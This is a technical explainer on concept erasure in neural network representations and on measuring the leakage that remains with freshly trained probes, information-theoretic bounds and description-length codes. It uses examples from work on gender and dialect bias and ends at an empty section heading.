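# Measuring what is left after concept removal: probe-based leakage scores and their pitfalls

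## What concept removal is and what a leakage score is meant to show

Concept removal, which most papers call concept erasure, means editing a neural network's internal representations so that they no longer reveal a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender. Fairness researchers use it to prevent, for example, a classifier that screens job applications from basing its decisions on the applicant's gender. Interpretability researchers remove a concept to estimate how much the network relied on it, by observing how the network behaves without it. To check that the concept is gone, researchers usually train a new classifier on the edited representations and measure how well it still predicts the attribute. The leakage score is this classifier's accuracy compared with that of blind guessing.

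### Vectors, labels, erasers and probes

The language model BERT turns a short biography into a list of 768 numbers, a vector called the representation. Larger models use longer lists. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, produces 4,096 numbers. Later parts of the network use these numbers rather than the text, so editing them can change what the network does.

Suppose each biography is labeled with the person's profession and gender, and gender is the concept we want to remove. For measurement, a concept is only its column of labels, so crude labels produce a crude score. Gender also need not correspond to a single one of the 768 numbers. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) found that in word embeddings (vectors for single words), the gender signal occupies dozens to hundreds of separate directions.

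The same paper defines the task formally. Given vectors x in a d-dimensional space, each with a label z, the task is to find a function g, the eraser, that maps each x to a vector g(x) from which nobody can predict z. A probe is a classifier that guesses a label from a vector. Ravfogel and colleagues call a set of vectors "guarded" with respect to a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class predicts z better than always guessing the most common label. A set of vectors can therefore be guarded against one class of classifiers but not another.

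*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines concept erasure as suppressing information about a concept while preserving the rest of the representation as far as possible. Either goal is easy to achieve alone. An eraser could remove gender by replacing every biography's vector with zeros, which would also remove everything else, or preserve profession by changing nothing.

Each of the two aims has its own measurement, and both measurements use probes. To measure leakage, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, train a probe from scratch on the edited vectors to predict the concept. They then compare its accuracy on held-out examples with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. To measure surgicality, they pick a control concept that should survive the edit (profession, in the biographies) and check how much accuracy a probe for it loses. "Leakage"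 has another meaning in work on concept bottleneck models, which are networks that predict their target through human-readable concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines it as information about the task that the predicted concepts carry beyond what the true concepts contain.

Removing a concept and preserving everything else can conflict because of correlations in the data, whichever erasure method is used. If most nurses in the data are women, a vector that perfectly preserves "nurse" still contains information about gender. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) assume that a representation consists of the concept and a remainder independent of it. They note that if the remainder also contains information about the concept, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are not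 possible together. On such data, a leakage score of zero can be judged a good result only alongside a measure of how much other information the edit removed.

### The erasers

Recent comparisons draw on a fairly small stock of erasers, which differ mainly in the kind of trace they go after.

- INLP (iterative nullspace projection), from Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, flattens the vectors along the direction which that classifier relied on, and repeats until a new linear classifier finds nothing to work with.
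- LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, computes from a formula, with no iterative training, the smallest edit that leaves linear classifiers no better off than a constant guess.
- IGBP (iterative gradient-based projection), from Iskander and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, repeatedly trains a neural-network classifier and uses its gradients to push each vector towards the boundary where that classifier cannot tell the classes apart.
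- Obliviator, from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trains a series of encoders to shrink a kernel measure of dependence between vector and concept, that is, a measure built on similarities between examples that also registers nonlinear dependence.
- MANCE (manifold aware concept erasure), from Avitan and colleagues, follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe but allows only edits along directions in which nearby natural representations already vary.
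- The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues compresses each vector into a code under a penalty for any dependence on the concept, while a decoder that receives the code and the concept label has to rebuild the original vector.

INLP and LEACE make linear edits against linear classifiers. The other four aim at nonlinear traces as well.

For some removal methods, g does not map a space to itself. The conditional autoencoder returns a code of 512 numbers whatever the length of the input, and Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may also differ in length from the original. The leakage score can still be computed, because a probe can be trained on vectors of any length. But the original model accepts only vectors of the original length, so its behavior on an output of a different length can't be observed without extra components.

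### The test beds

Three datasets appear often. The table gives the label shares that Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues report for the two text datasets, and the setup that Avitan and colleagues use for the image dataset.

| Test bed | Examples | Concept to remove | Shares of the concept's classes | What should survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Short biographies | Gender | 53.7% male, 46.3% female | Profession (28 classes) |
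| DIAL-Sentiment | Tweets | Race, inferred from dialect | 63.07% Standard American English, 36.93% African-American English | Happy or sad sentiment |
| DIAL-Mention | Tweets | Race, inferred from dialect | 50% each | Whether the tweet mentions another user |
| CelebA | Photographs of faces | Each of 40 yes-or-no attributes in turn | Differ by attribute | Five other attributes |

The shares matter because they set the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A probe with 60% accuracy is 6.3 points above that baseline on Bias in Bios and 10 points above it on DIAL-Mention, but about 3 points below it on DIAL-Sentiment, where the most common class is "Standard American English". Professors make up about 30% of the biographies in Bias in Bios, so a profession probe could also score about 30% by always guessing "professor".

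Simai and colleagues state in their ethics note that the race labels in DIAL are proxies based on dialect, and that the writers of the tweets did not report their own race. A low leakage score on DIAL is therefore evidence that a probe cannot separate two dialect classes. We cannot tell from these labels whether the probe could still detect the writers' race from some other cue.

CelebA makes it possible to vary the difficulty of erasure. Avitan and colleagues embed the photographs with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one space, and erase each of the 40 attributes twice. The controls are the five attributes that correlate most with the target in one run, and the five that correlate least in the other. When the target is "Male", the most correlated control is "Wearing Lipstick", with an absolute correlation of about 0.80, so it is hard to erase information about the person's sex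 while keeping information about lipstick.

### Present, extractable, used

A leakage score measures how well one probe predicts the concept from the edited vectors. People nevertheless use it to answer three questions that can have different answers: whether the edited vectors contain information about the concept, whether a given kind of probe can extract it, and whether the model uses it.

Information about gender is absent from the edited vectors if their distribution is exactly the same for men and for women, so that vector and label are independent and their mutual information (the amount that one variable reveals about another) is zero. The literature calls this nonlinear guardedness, since no predictor of any form can then beat a constant guess. An edit that can be exactly undone therefore removes no information in this sense, however badly a probe does on the edited vectors. Simai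 and colleagues tested this on the hidden states of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the toxicity of the prompt as the concept and 50% as chance accuracy. Probes predicted toxicity from the unedited states with 86.8% accuracy. After MiMiC, an edit that matches the means and covariances of two groups, newly trained probes reached only 71.3%, which looks like substantial removal. When the researchers applied the inverse of the edit and trained probes again, accuracy went back up to 84.9%.

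Extractability depends on who is trying. Belrose and colleagues express it through a quantity called V-information, where V is a family of classifiers, for instance all linear ones. With the usual cross-entropy loss one can write it as

V-information = (lowest expected loss of any constant guess) − (lowest expected loss of any classifier in V).

If the difference is zero, the vectors are guarded against V. When V is the linear family and the difference is zero for every convex loss, this property is called linear guardedness. V-information is a lower bound on mutual information, so a positive value shows that the concept is present, but a value of zero shows only that this family cannot recover it. In an early example, Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word embeddings. A linear classifier could at first identify the words' gender lean every time. After INLP, a linear classifier scored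 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer scored 85.0%. They had expected this because INLP targets only linear classifiers, but a linear probe alone would have detected no leakage.

A particular training run may also fail to extract information that the same type of classifier could extract. Akbari and colleagues saw this when testing a simplified version of their own method. Their neural-network probes scored at chance on the edited vectors, while a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw very intricate boundaries, reached about 80%. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there and the networks were capable of using it, but they had not learned to do so in the first round of training. A high score on held-out data is therefore fairly strong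 evidence that the concept is still present, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is gone. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their own figures as measurements under a fixed probe protocol and not as guarantees that the concept is unrecoverable.

Fairness and interpretability researchers mostly care about whether a model uses a concept, which is the question furthest from what a leakage score measures. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that "use" is often vague and that its meaning varies with the application, so they settle for a necessary condition. If a model uses gender, its outputs must share information with gender, and so must the hidden states that produce them. A model therefore cannot be using a concept if its hidden states contain no information about it. But a probe's failure to find the concept rules out use only if the probe's family is expressive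 enough relative to the model.

That condition looks reasonable in one simple arrangement. Ravfogel and colleagues place their eraser directly before the last layer of a classifier and retrain that layer. The layer is linear, so a linear probe has the same form as the part of the network that will receive the vectors. If the same eraser is placed in the middle of a deep network, a linear probe no longer matches what follows, because the later layers are nonlinear and may recover what the probe missed.

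A high leakage score also doesn't show that a model uses the concept. A network can encode gender in its vectors without using it, and a probe trained to find gender will still detect it. Simai and colleagues found a sharp difference between probe results and model behaviour, though they were studying steering (pushing a representation towards another value of the concept) rather than erasure. They took hidden states that the language model Llama-2-7B produced from biographies and shifted them towards the other gender with activation addition, which adds a fixed vector to the state. In 92.6% of cases, the model then gave more probability to words of the new gender than to words of the old one. Yet new probes trained on the shifted states recovered the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the shift. Using these probes to predict which gender's words the model would favour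 would therefore have given the wrong answer in most cases.

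## Training a fresh probe after the edit

A leakage score has to come from a new probe trained on the edited vectors, because a classifier trained before the edit, or used to make it, can fail on those vectors even when the concept is still perfectly recoverable from them.

### The protocol

Avitan and colleagues follow a recent version of the protocol. With gender as the concept, it runs as follows:

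1. Draw 12,000 labeled biographies and split them into 7,200 for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing, with the same label proportions in each part.
2. Fit the eraser on the training vectors and their gender labels.
3. Apply the fitted eraser to the vectors in all three parts.
4. Train a new probe, starting from random weights, to predict gender from the edited training vectors.
5. Stop the training once the probe no longer improves on the edited validation vectors.
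6. Score the probe on the edited test vectors and compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, here 53.9%.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 on the unedited vectors.

Step 3 requires an eraser that can edit a vector without its concept label, since nobody would know the gender of a new applicant. The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues can do this because only its decoder needs the label.

Step 7 measures a probe's accuracy on the unedited vectors, to show how much there was to remove. Without this baseline, a score of 55% on the edited vectors could be a large reduction from 95% or no reduction. Simai and colleagues call the baseline the headroom, and they measure it with a probe of the same design as the one they train on the edited vectors. If the designs differed, a drop in accuracy could come from the change of probe.

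### Why the old probe will not do

A probe trained on the unedited vectors can miss information that remains after the edit, though reusing it takes less compute than training a fresh one. Suppose a feature is +1 for every man and −1 for every woman, with equal numbers of each. A probe trained on this feature puts its threshold at 0 and scores 100%. If an edit adds 3 to every value, men have 4 and women have 2. Both values lie above the old threshold, so the old probe labels everyone a man and scores 50%, the majority baseline. A fresh probe puts its threshold at 3 and scores 100%.

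The edit removed no information, since subtracting 3 undoes it. It only shifted the data relative to the old probe's decision boundary.

An edit that flips the sign of every value would lower the old probe's accuracy even further, to 0%. For a two-class concept, reversing the probe's answers would then make them all correct, so the concept would still be fully recoverable, even though the score might look like erasure beyond chance.

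An old probe can still show whether a classifier trained on the original vectors assigns edited vectors to a given class. Simai and colleagues use one this way to test steering. In a simulation with four classes, they convert vectors from one class to another and count how often a frozen classifier, trained on unedited vectors, assigns the new class. They train a new probe to measure erasure in the same simulation.

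### Co-trained adversaries and fresh attackers

Avitan and colleagues credit the fresh-probe protocol to *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). That paper tested adversarial training, which is meant to remove a concept while the network is being trained. The network has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into a vector. A task classifier uses the vector to predict, for example, whether the tweet is happy or sad. An adversary, a small neural network with one hidden layer, uses the same vector to predict the concept, such as race.

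All three parts train together. The adversary's weights change so as to lower its own loss, while the encoder's weights change so as to lower

task loss − λ × adversary loss,

where λ sets how much weight the removal gets. The encoder therefore drifts towards vectors that help the task classifier and mislead the adversary. If the classes are equally common and the adversary's accuracy falls to 50%, the concept appears to be gone.

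Elazar and Goldberg tested for leakage by training another network, a fresh probe they called the attacker, after the encoder had finished training. The attacker had access only to the encoder's vectors, not to the encoder or the text. They counted the concept as leaked if the attacker beat chance on examples it had not trained on.

On the tweets with sentiment and race labels, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% early in training and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0%. The two networks had the same architecture, were trained on the same tweets and were scored on the same development tweets, so a larger probe or easier data cannot explain the gap.

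The table shows all four settings. The gender and age labels come from PAN16, a collection of tweets by 436 users. Each dataset is balanced, so chance is 50%. For the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg mostly report the gap between its accuracy and the attacker's. Their figures are consistent only if both accuracies are measured as distances from 50%, which the last column assumes.

| Task | Concept | Attacker, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with adversary | Adversary's distance from 50% |
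|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 points |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 points |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 points |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 points |

Adversarial training removed some information in every setting, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. For gender, the attacker's accuracy was 10.1 points above chance without adversarial training and 8.5 points above chance with it.

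Attackers whose average accuracy is close to chance, such as 56%, can still recover the label of a minority of tweets quite reliably. To find these tweets, Elazar and Goldberg repeated the adversarial training with ten random seeds and trained ten attackers. At least nine of the ten gave the same label to 946 of the roughly 10,000 development tweets, and that label was correct for 776 of them. Ten attackers guessing at random would reach this level of agreement on about 215 tweets and be right on about half of those. Many of the tweets Elazar and Goldberg found contained telling spellings such as "Bestfrand".

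Elazar and Goldberg tested whether adversarial training had removed the concept from the encodings of at least the tweets used in that training. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the concept had leaked even there. The attacker for race in the sentiment setting scored 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, although a 2019 re-examination disputed how well such attackers generalize to new samples.

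Elazar and Goldberg then tried to fix the problem with stronger adversaries:

- They enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. In the sentiment and race setting, no larger adversary did better than the original. For gender the best size was 8,000, and for age it was 500.
- They raised λ. This helped for gender and age, but for race a value of 3 increased the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%. At 5, the sentiment classifier itself fell to 50%.
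- They trained several adversaries at once. With two, the attacker's accuracy for race rose slightly to 57.4%, and with five it fell to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn the main task.
- They reset the adversary's weights at intervals during training, which brought no improvement over the other methods.

None of these changes stopped the leakage completely. The results for gender also suggest that the adversary's accuracy is a poor guide to which encoder leaks less. The standard adversary ended about 0.5 points from chance, and the attacker then scored 58.5%. An adversary with 5,000 hidden units ended farther from chance, at about 4 points, but the attacker scored only 55.6%.

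Elazar and Goldberg call the gap between adversary and attacker surprising, and their tests do not establish its cause. The shifted feature suggests a plausible one. The encoder can lower its loss by moving vectors to the wrong side of the adversary's current boundary without making the classes any harder to separate. The adversary then adjusts, and the encoder moves the vectors again. The adversary's accuracy can stay at 50% while this repeats, but a probe trained after the vectors stop moving has time to find the boundary.

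They also note that an earlier paper on private text representations reported only the adversary's accuracy. They advise verifying removal with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

### Removing a single direction

An old probe need not be a neural network. Early work on gender bias in word embeddings measured the bias of a word by a fixed formula:

bias of a word = (vector of the word) · (vector of "he" − vector of "she").

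The dot product is large and positive for words that lean towards "he" and negative for words that lean towards "she". Used as a classifier, it is a linear probe with fixed weights. Two well-known debiasing methods tried to shrink this dot product. Hard-Debiased (2016) sets the component of every neutral word along a gender direction to zero. GN-GloVe (2018) trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can drop. Both greatly reduced the measured bias.

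Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether a new classifier could still recover the gender lean. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", and took the 5,000 remaining words with the strongest original bias, half leaning male and half female. They trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000, so chance was 50%. It scored 88.88% on the Hard-Debiased vectors, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. It scored 96.53% on GN-GloVe, compared with 98.65% on ordinary GloVe embeddings trained on the same text. The bias was largely gone by the formula, but a fresh probe could still detect it in most of these words.

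Gonen and Goldberg argue that debiasing leaves most distances between words unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For a list of professions, they compared each word's original bias with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbors. The correlation was 0.747 in the original embeddings and 0.606 in the Hard-Debiased ones.

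Another experiment in the same paper suggests that recovering the gender lean did not require the curved boundaries that the support vector machine could draw. In it, k-means, which uses no labels, sorted the vectors of the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters. The clusters matched the original gender lean for 92.5% of the words with Hard-Debiased and 85.6% with GN-GloVe. With two clusters, k-means divides the space by a flat boundary, which a linear classifier could also have drawn. Much of the remaining signal was therefore linear and lay in directions that the methods had not removed.

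These accuracies are weak evidence about the vocabulary as a whole. Gonen and Goldberg chose only the most gender-biased of 26,189 words for Hard-Debiased and 47,698 for GN-GloVe, and these are probably the easiest to classify. The labels also come from the original projection onto "he" minus "she". The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can recover the old bias score after debiasing, but not necessarily an independent judgment of each word's gender associations.

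### The probe inside an iterative eraser

Many erasers have an internal probe. MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, edits the vectors for 60 rounds by following the gradient of its probe. Every eight rounds, it replaces the probe with a new one trained from scratch on the current vectors.

Retraining the probe during editing helps for the same reason as using a fresh probe at the end. The first edits remove the signal that is easiest to detect, and the current probe may then be of little further use. A new probe can detect weaker traces, which the next edits can target. Avitan and colleagues retrain every eight rounds rather than every round to save time.

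The internal probe's final accuracy is a poor leakage score, even though this probe is stronger than the fresh one, with 512 hidden units and 800 training steps compared with 128 and 200. The eraser computes its edits from the internal probe's gradients, so the probe's failure shows mainly that the edits did what they were designed to do. The internal probe is also out of date for most of the run. It is retrained every eight rounds out of 60, so the last retraining is at the start of round 57, and four rounds of edits follow it.

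INLP comes closer to a real measurement because it tests the vectors with a new linear classifier in every round. But it stops only when that classifier fails, so every completed run ends with a failed classifier. A nonlinear probe may still succeed, as the earlier test on word embeddings showed.

### What to state alongside a score

Two teams could follow the protocol on the same model and get different scores, because it leaves several choices open. A report of a leakage score should state at least these:

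- **Layer.** Avitan and colleagues take their text vectors from the middle layer of each language model, whereas Simai and colleagues use the final layer in their toxicity experiments. A score for one layer need not hold for another.
- **Token pooling.** A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), but the probe needs one vector per text. Simai and colleagues use the vector of a special opening marker for BERT and the average over all tokens for their other models. Averaging can hide a concept. If a feature is +5 and −5 on the two tokens of every text by a man, and 0 on both tokens of every text by a woman, the average is 0 for everyone.
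- **Preprocessing.** In the example of the shifted feature, subtracting the mean from the edited values turns 4 and 2 back into +1 and −1, and the old probe's accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. The selection of examples matters too. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets whose race label had a confidence above 80%.
- **Probe.** Its type and size affect what it can detect.
- **Training budget.** Elazar and Goldberg's default was 100 passes through the training data in batches of 32. For their 166,000 race-labeled tweets, that comes to roughly half a million updates, compared with at most 200 for the fresh probe of Avitan and colleagues.
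- **Random seeds.** Chance affects the split, the probe's starting weights and often the eraser, so a report should give the number of runs and how much the scores varied.

A result from Avitan and colleagues shows why the last two matter. They applied LEACE to gender in vectors from 13 language models, and a fresh probe then scored 74.3% on average. For one model, Gemma-3-12B, it scored 53.9%, exactly the majority baseline, as if LEACE had removed gender completely. But when they removed further directions from the same vectors, a new probe scored 60.6%.

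Removing directions cannot add information about gender. The first probe could have represented the second probe's decision rule, because a neural network can include the projection that removes those directions in its first-layer weights. The first probe probably did not learn to use information that was there, and perhaps guessed the most common class for every biography. Longer training or a few more seeds might have revealed this failure.

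## Turning probe results into a leakage score

A fresh probe gives each held-out vector a probability for every class. Researchers condense these probabilities into one score, and how they calculate it can determine whether an edit appears to have worked.

### Accuracy above the majority baseline

Avitan and colleagues use a common score that they call D_S:

D_S = S − S_floor,

where S is the fresh probe's accuracy on the test vectors and S_floor is the majority baseline. When their probe scored 74.3% for gender after LEACE, against a baseline of 53.9%, D_S was 20.4 percentage points.

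D_S can be negative because sampling error alone can put a useless probe slightly below the baseline. Avitan and colleagues therefore use the absolute value, |D_S|, to choose among successive versions of an edit, and they count an edit as "at chance" if |D_S| is at most 0.5 points. If they chose the lowest signed value, they would prefer an edit with a D_S of −3 to one with a D_S of 0. Their results tables mostly give the signed value, which shows the direction of the deviation.

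Signed and absolute scores also average differently. Scores of +4 and −4 have a signed mean of 0, which hides the +4, and an absolute mean of 4. But random errors don't cancel in an absolute mean, so it stays above zero even if every erasure is perfect.

The maximum D_S also depends on the concept. It is 46.1 points for gender, where the baseline is 53.9%, but only 5 points for an attribute that 95% of examples share. A mean over the 40 CelebA attributes combines scores with different maximums.

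### How accuracy can hide leakage

Suppose 63% of examples belong to the majority class and 37% to the minority class, roughly the dialect shares in DIAL-Sentiment. After an edit, every vector has one of two equally common values, u or v. The majority class makes up 75% of the vectors at u and 51% of those at v. Out of 1,000 vectors, that gives:

| Edited vector | Majority class | Minority class | Best guess |
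|---|---|---|---|
| u | 375 | 125 | Majority |
| v | 255 | 245 | Majority |
| Total | 630 | 370 | |

The majority class is the better guess at both values, so the most accurate possible probe always guesses it. That probe's accuracy is 63%, and D_S is 0. But the vector contains information about the concept, because the majority class is much more likely at u than at v. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because the difference doesn't change the best guess.

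Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, can detect this leakage. A constant guess scores 50% whatever the class proportions. A probe that answers "majority" at u and "minority" at v is right for 375 of the 630 majority examples (59.5%) and 245 of the 370 minority examples (66.2%), so its balanced accuracy is 62.9%. Its ordinary accuracy is 62%, while a probe that ignores the vector and always answers "majority" gets 63%, so D_S is −1 even though the first probe uses leaked information.

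Balanced accuracy can still miss leakage if an ordinary probe is used with the usual threshold of 0.5. A well-trained probe gives the majority class a probability of 0.75 at u and 0.51 at v, so it predicts the majority class every time and has a balanced accuracy of 50%. To reach 62.9%, the researcher has to raise the threshold to about 0.63, the majority share, or give both classes equal weight in training.

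The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random majority example gets a higher score than a random minority example, with ties counting as half. Here it is also 62.9%, compared with 50% for a constant score. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so it does not show whether its probabilities are accurate.

Cross-entropy uses the probe's probabilities by averaging −log₂ of the probability given to the correct class, measured in bits. The best constant prediction, 0.63 for the majority class, has a cross-entropy of 0.951 bits per example. The best probe has 0.905 bits, so using the vector reduces cross-entropy by about 0.045 bits, or 5% of the original uncertainty.

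The table compares three probes on these vectors. All three have an accuracy of 63% and a D_S of 0.

| Majority-class probability at u | Majority-class probability at v | AUC | Saving in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.63 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 62.9% | 0.045 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 62.9% | −0.117 bits |

The probe in the last row ranks the vectors correctly but is overconfident at u, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Makonnen and colleagues met the same problem when estimating leakage in concept bottleneck models from the difference between two classifiers' cross-entropies. They correct the probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a single fitted number. Dividing the overconfident probe's log-odds by 2.68 changes its probability of 0.95 to 0.75 and its 0.51 to 0.504, which restores the saving of 0.045 bits.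 Some of Makonnen and colleagues' estimates were still negative, although true information cannot be, and how often this happened depended on the classifier.

### Why a probe gives only a lower bound

A saving in cross-entropy can't exceed the information that the vector contains about the concept, but it can fall short by any amount. Let C be the concept, Z the edited vector, p the true probabilities and q the probe's probabilities. For any probe,

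H(C) − E[−log q(C|Z)] ≤ I(Z;C).

The concept's entropy, H(C), equals the cross-entropy of the best constant prediction. The probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples is E[−log q(C|Z)]. The mutual information, I(Z;C), equals H(C) − H(C|Z), where H(C|Z) is the uncertainty about the concept that remains for someone who sees the vector and knows the true probabilities.

To derive the bound, split the probe's cross-entropy into two parts:

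E[−log q(C|Z)] = H(C|Z) + E[KL(p(C|Z) ‖ q(C|Z))].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of using q when the true probabilities are p. Subtracting both sides from H(C) gives

H(C) − E[−log q(C|Z)] = I(Z;C) − E[KL(p(C|Z) ‖ q(C|Z))].

The divergence is never negative, so the left side cannot exceed I(Z;C). The two are equal only if the probe gives the true probabilities for all vectors except a set with probability zero. The probe with probabilities 0.75 and 0.51 meets this condition. The left side is 0.045 bits below I(Z;C) for the constant probe and 0.162 bits below it for the overconfident one.

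A positive score proves leakage if it is measured precisely enough, but a score of zero or less is compatible with any amount of leakage. If several probes give different scores for the same edit, the highest is the most informative, allowing for sampling error. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, for probing in general, the best-performing probe gives the best estimate of mutual information, however complex the probe is. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) therefore treats the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data as the best.

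The probe's loss must be measured on held-out data because the bound applies to expected loss on new examples. A probe that has memorized its training labels can have almost no loss on them, even if the vectors are pure noise. Subtracting that loss from H(C) would then give a leakage score close to H(C).

### Information that a family of probes can use

A probe's score can fall below the mutual information because no probe of its type can do better, or because training did not find a better one. To tell these cases apart, we need a measure of what the best probe of that type could achieve.

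Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define such a measure. This is V-information, the quantity behind linear guardedness, also called usable information: the most that a family of predictors can save in expected cross-entropy by using the vector. They require that every predictor in the family can be replaced by one that ignores the vector, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If the family also includes every constant prediction, then

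score of a trained probe ≤ usable information for its family ≤ mutual information.

A probe's estimate can fall below usable information because training is imperfect, and usable information can fall below mutual information because the probe family is limited. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) describes the second gap for linear probes, whose limited capacity keeps their estimates below the true mutual information.

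Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation could decrypt a message and learn everything in it, so encryption leaves the mutual information unchanged. But a reader with ordinary language skills can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) notes that a linear probe may similarly be unable to use information about a label when a vector encodes it in a highly nonlinear form.

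An edit can raise a linear leakage score without adding any information about the concept. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is the sign of their product. The vector determines the concept completely, but no linear probe can achieve a lower log loss than a constant guess. If an edit replaces a with ab, a linear probe can recover the concept every time. The mutual information between the vector and the concept is 1 bit before and after the edit, but the information usable by linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit.

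Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples has an error of at most

4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N).

B is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities. R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise in N examples. For many families, R shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling N roughly halves the bound. A very flexible family has a larger R, so it needs more data for the same precision.

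The score applies only to the probe family the researcher chose. On three fairness datasets, Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover it with several families. The features usually leaked least to the family used in training.

### How easily a probe can find the concept

Two edits can leave the same amount of usable information but differ in how many examples a probe needs to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If the vectors reveal the concept clearly, a short message is enough.

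Their online code works as follows:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using the vectors, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, with the same random seed, on all labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

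Nobody actually sends anything. The researcher trains the probe on growing portions of the data and adds up its losses on each next block. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the dataset, and each later block roughly doubles the share that Bob has, until he has all of it. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their vectors),

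where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

The next table uses invented losses for two erasers and 1,600 examples of a balanced two-class concept.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Eraser A, bits per label | Eraser B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
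| 401–800 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 710 bits | 980 bits |

With 800 training examples, the probes do equally well on both sets of vectors, so ordinary cross-entropy would give both erasers the same score. The online code is longer for eraser B because the probe takes more examples to learn the concept. Researchers often report compression, the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code. The uniform code here takes 1,600 bits, which gives a compression of 2.25 for A and 1.63 for B. A higher value means the concept is easier to extract.

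Voita and Titov separate this learning cost by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the data. If that loss is also 0.4 bits per label, or 640 bits in total, the learning cost is 70 bits for A and 340 bits for B. Their alternative, the variational code, charges directly for describing the probe's weights:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + expected cross-entropy of the labels,

where α is a distribution over weights agreed in advance and β is the one learned from the data. A simple rule is cheap to describe and a complicated one is expensive. The two codes gave similar results in their experiments, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists them as the two standard methods for neural networks.

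One of these experiments shows how accuracy can mislead. Voita and Titov trained probes on the lowest layer of the language model ELMo to predict either real part-of-speech tags or tags assigned at random to each word type. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online code took 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones, because learning an arbitrary tag for every word takes more examples than learning a regular pattern. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

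This experiment did not involve erasure, but *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applies the online code to representations from which demographic information should be gone. For such representations, a long code is weaker evidence of removal than it may seem. Eraser B's code is longer than eraser A's, but someone with 800 labeled examples could recover the concept equally well from either eraser's output. The online code also gives a looser lower bound on mutual information than the final probe does, because it includes the losses of the early, poorly trained probes.

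### When debiasing made a bias easier to extract

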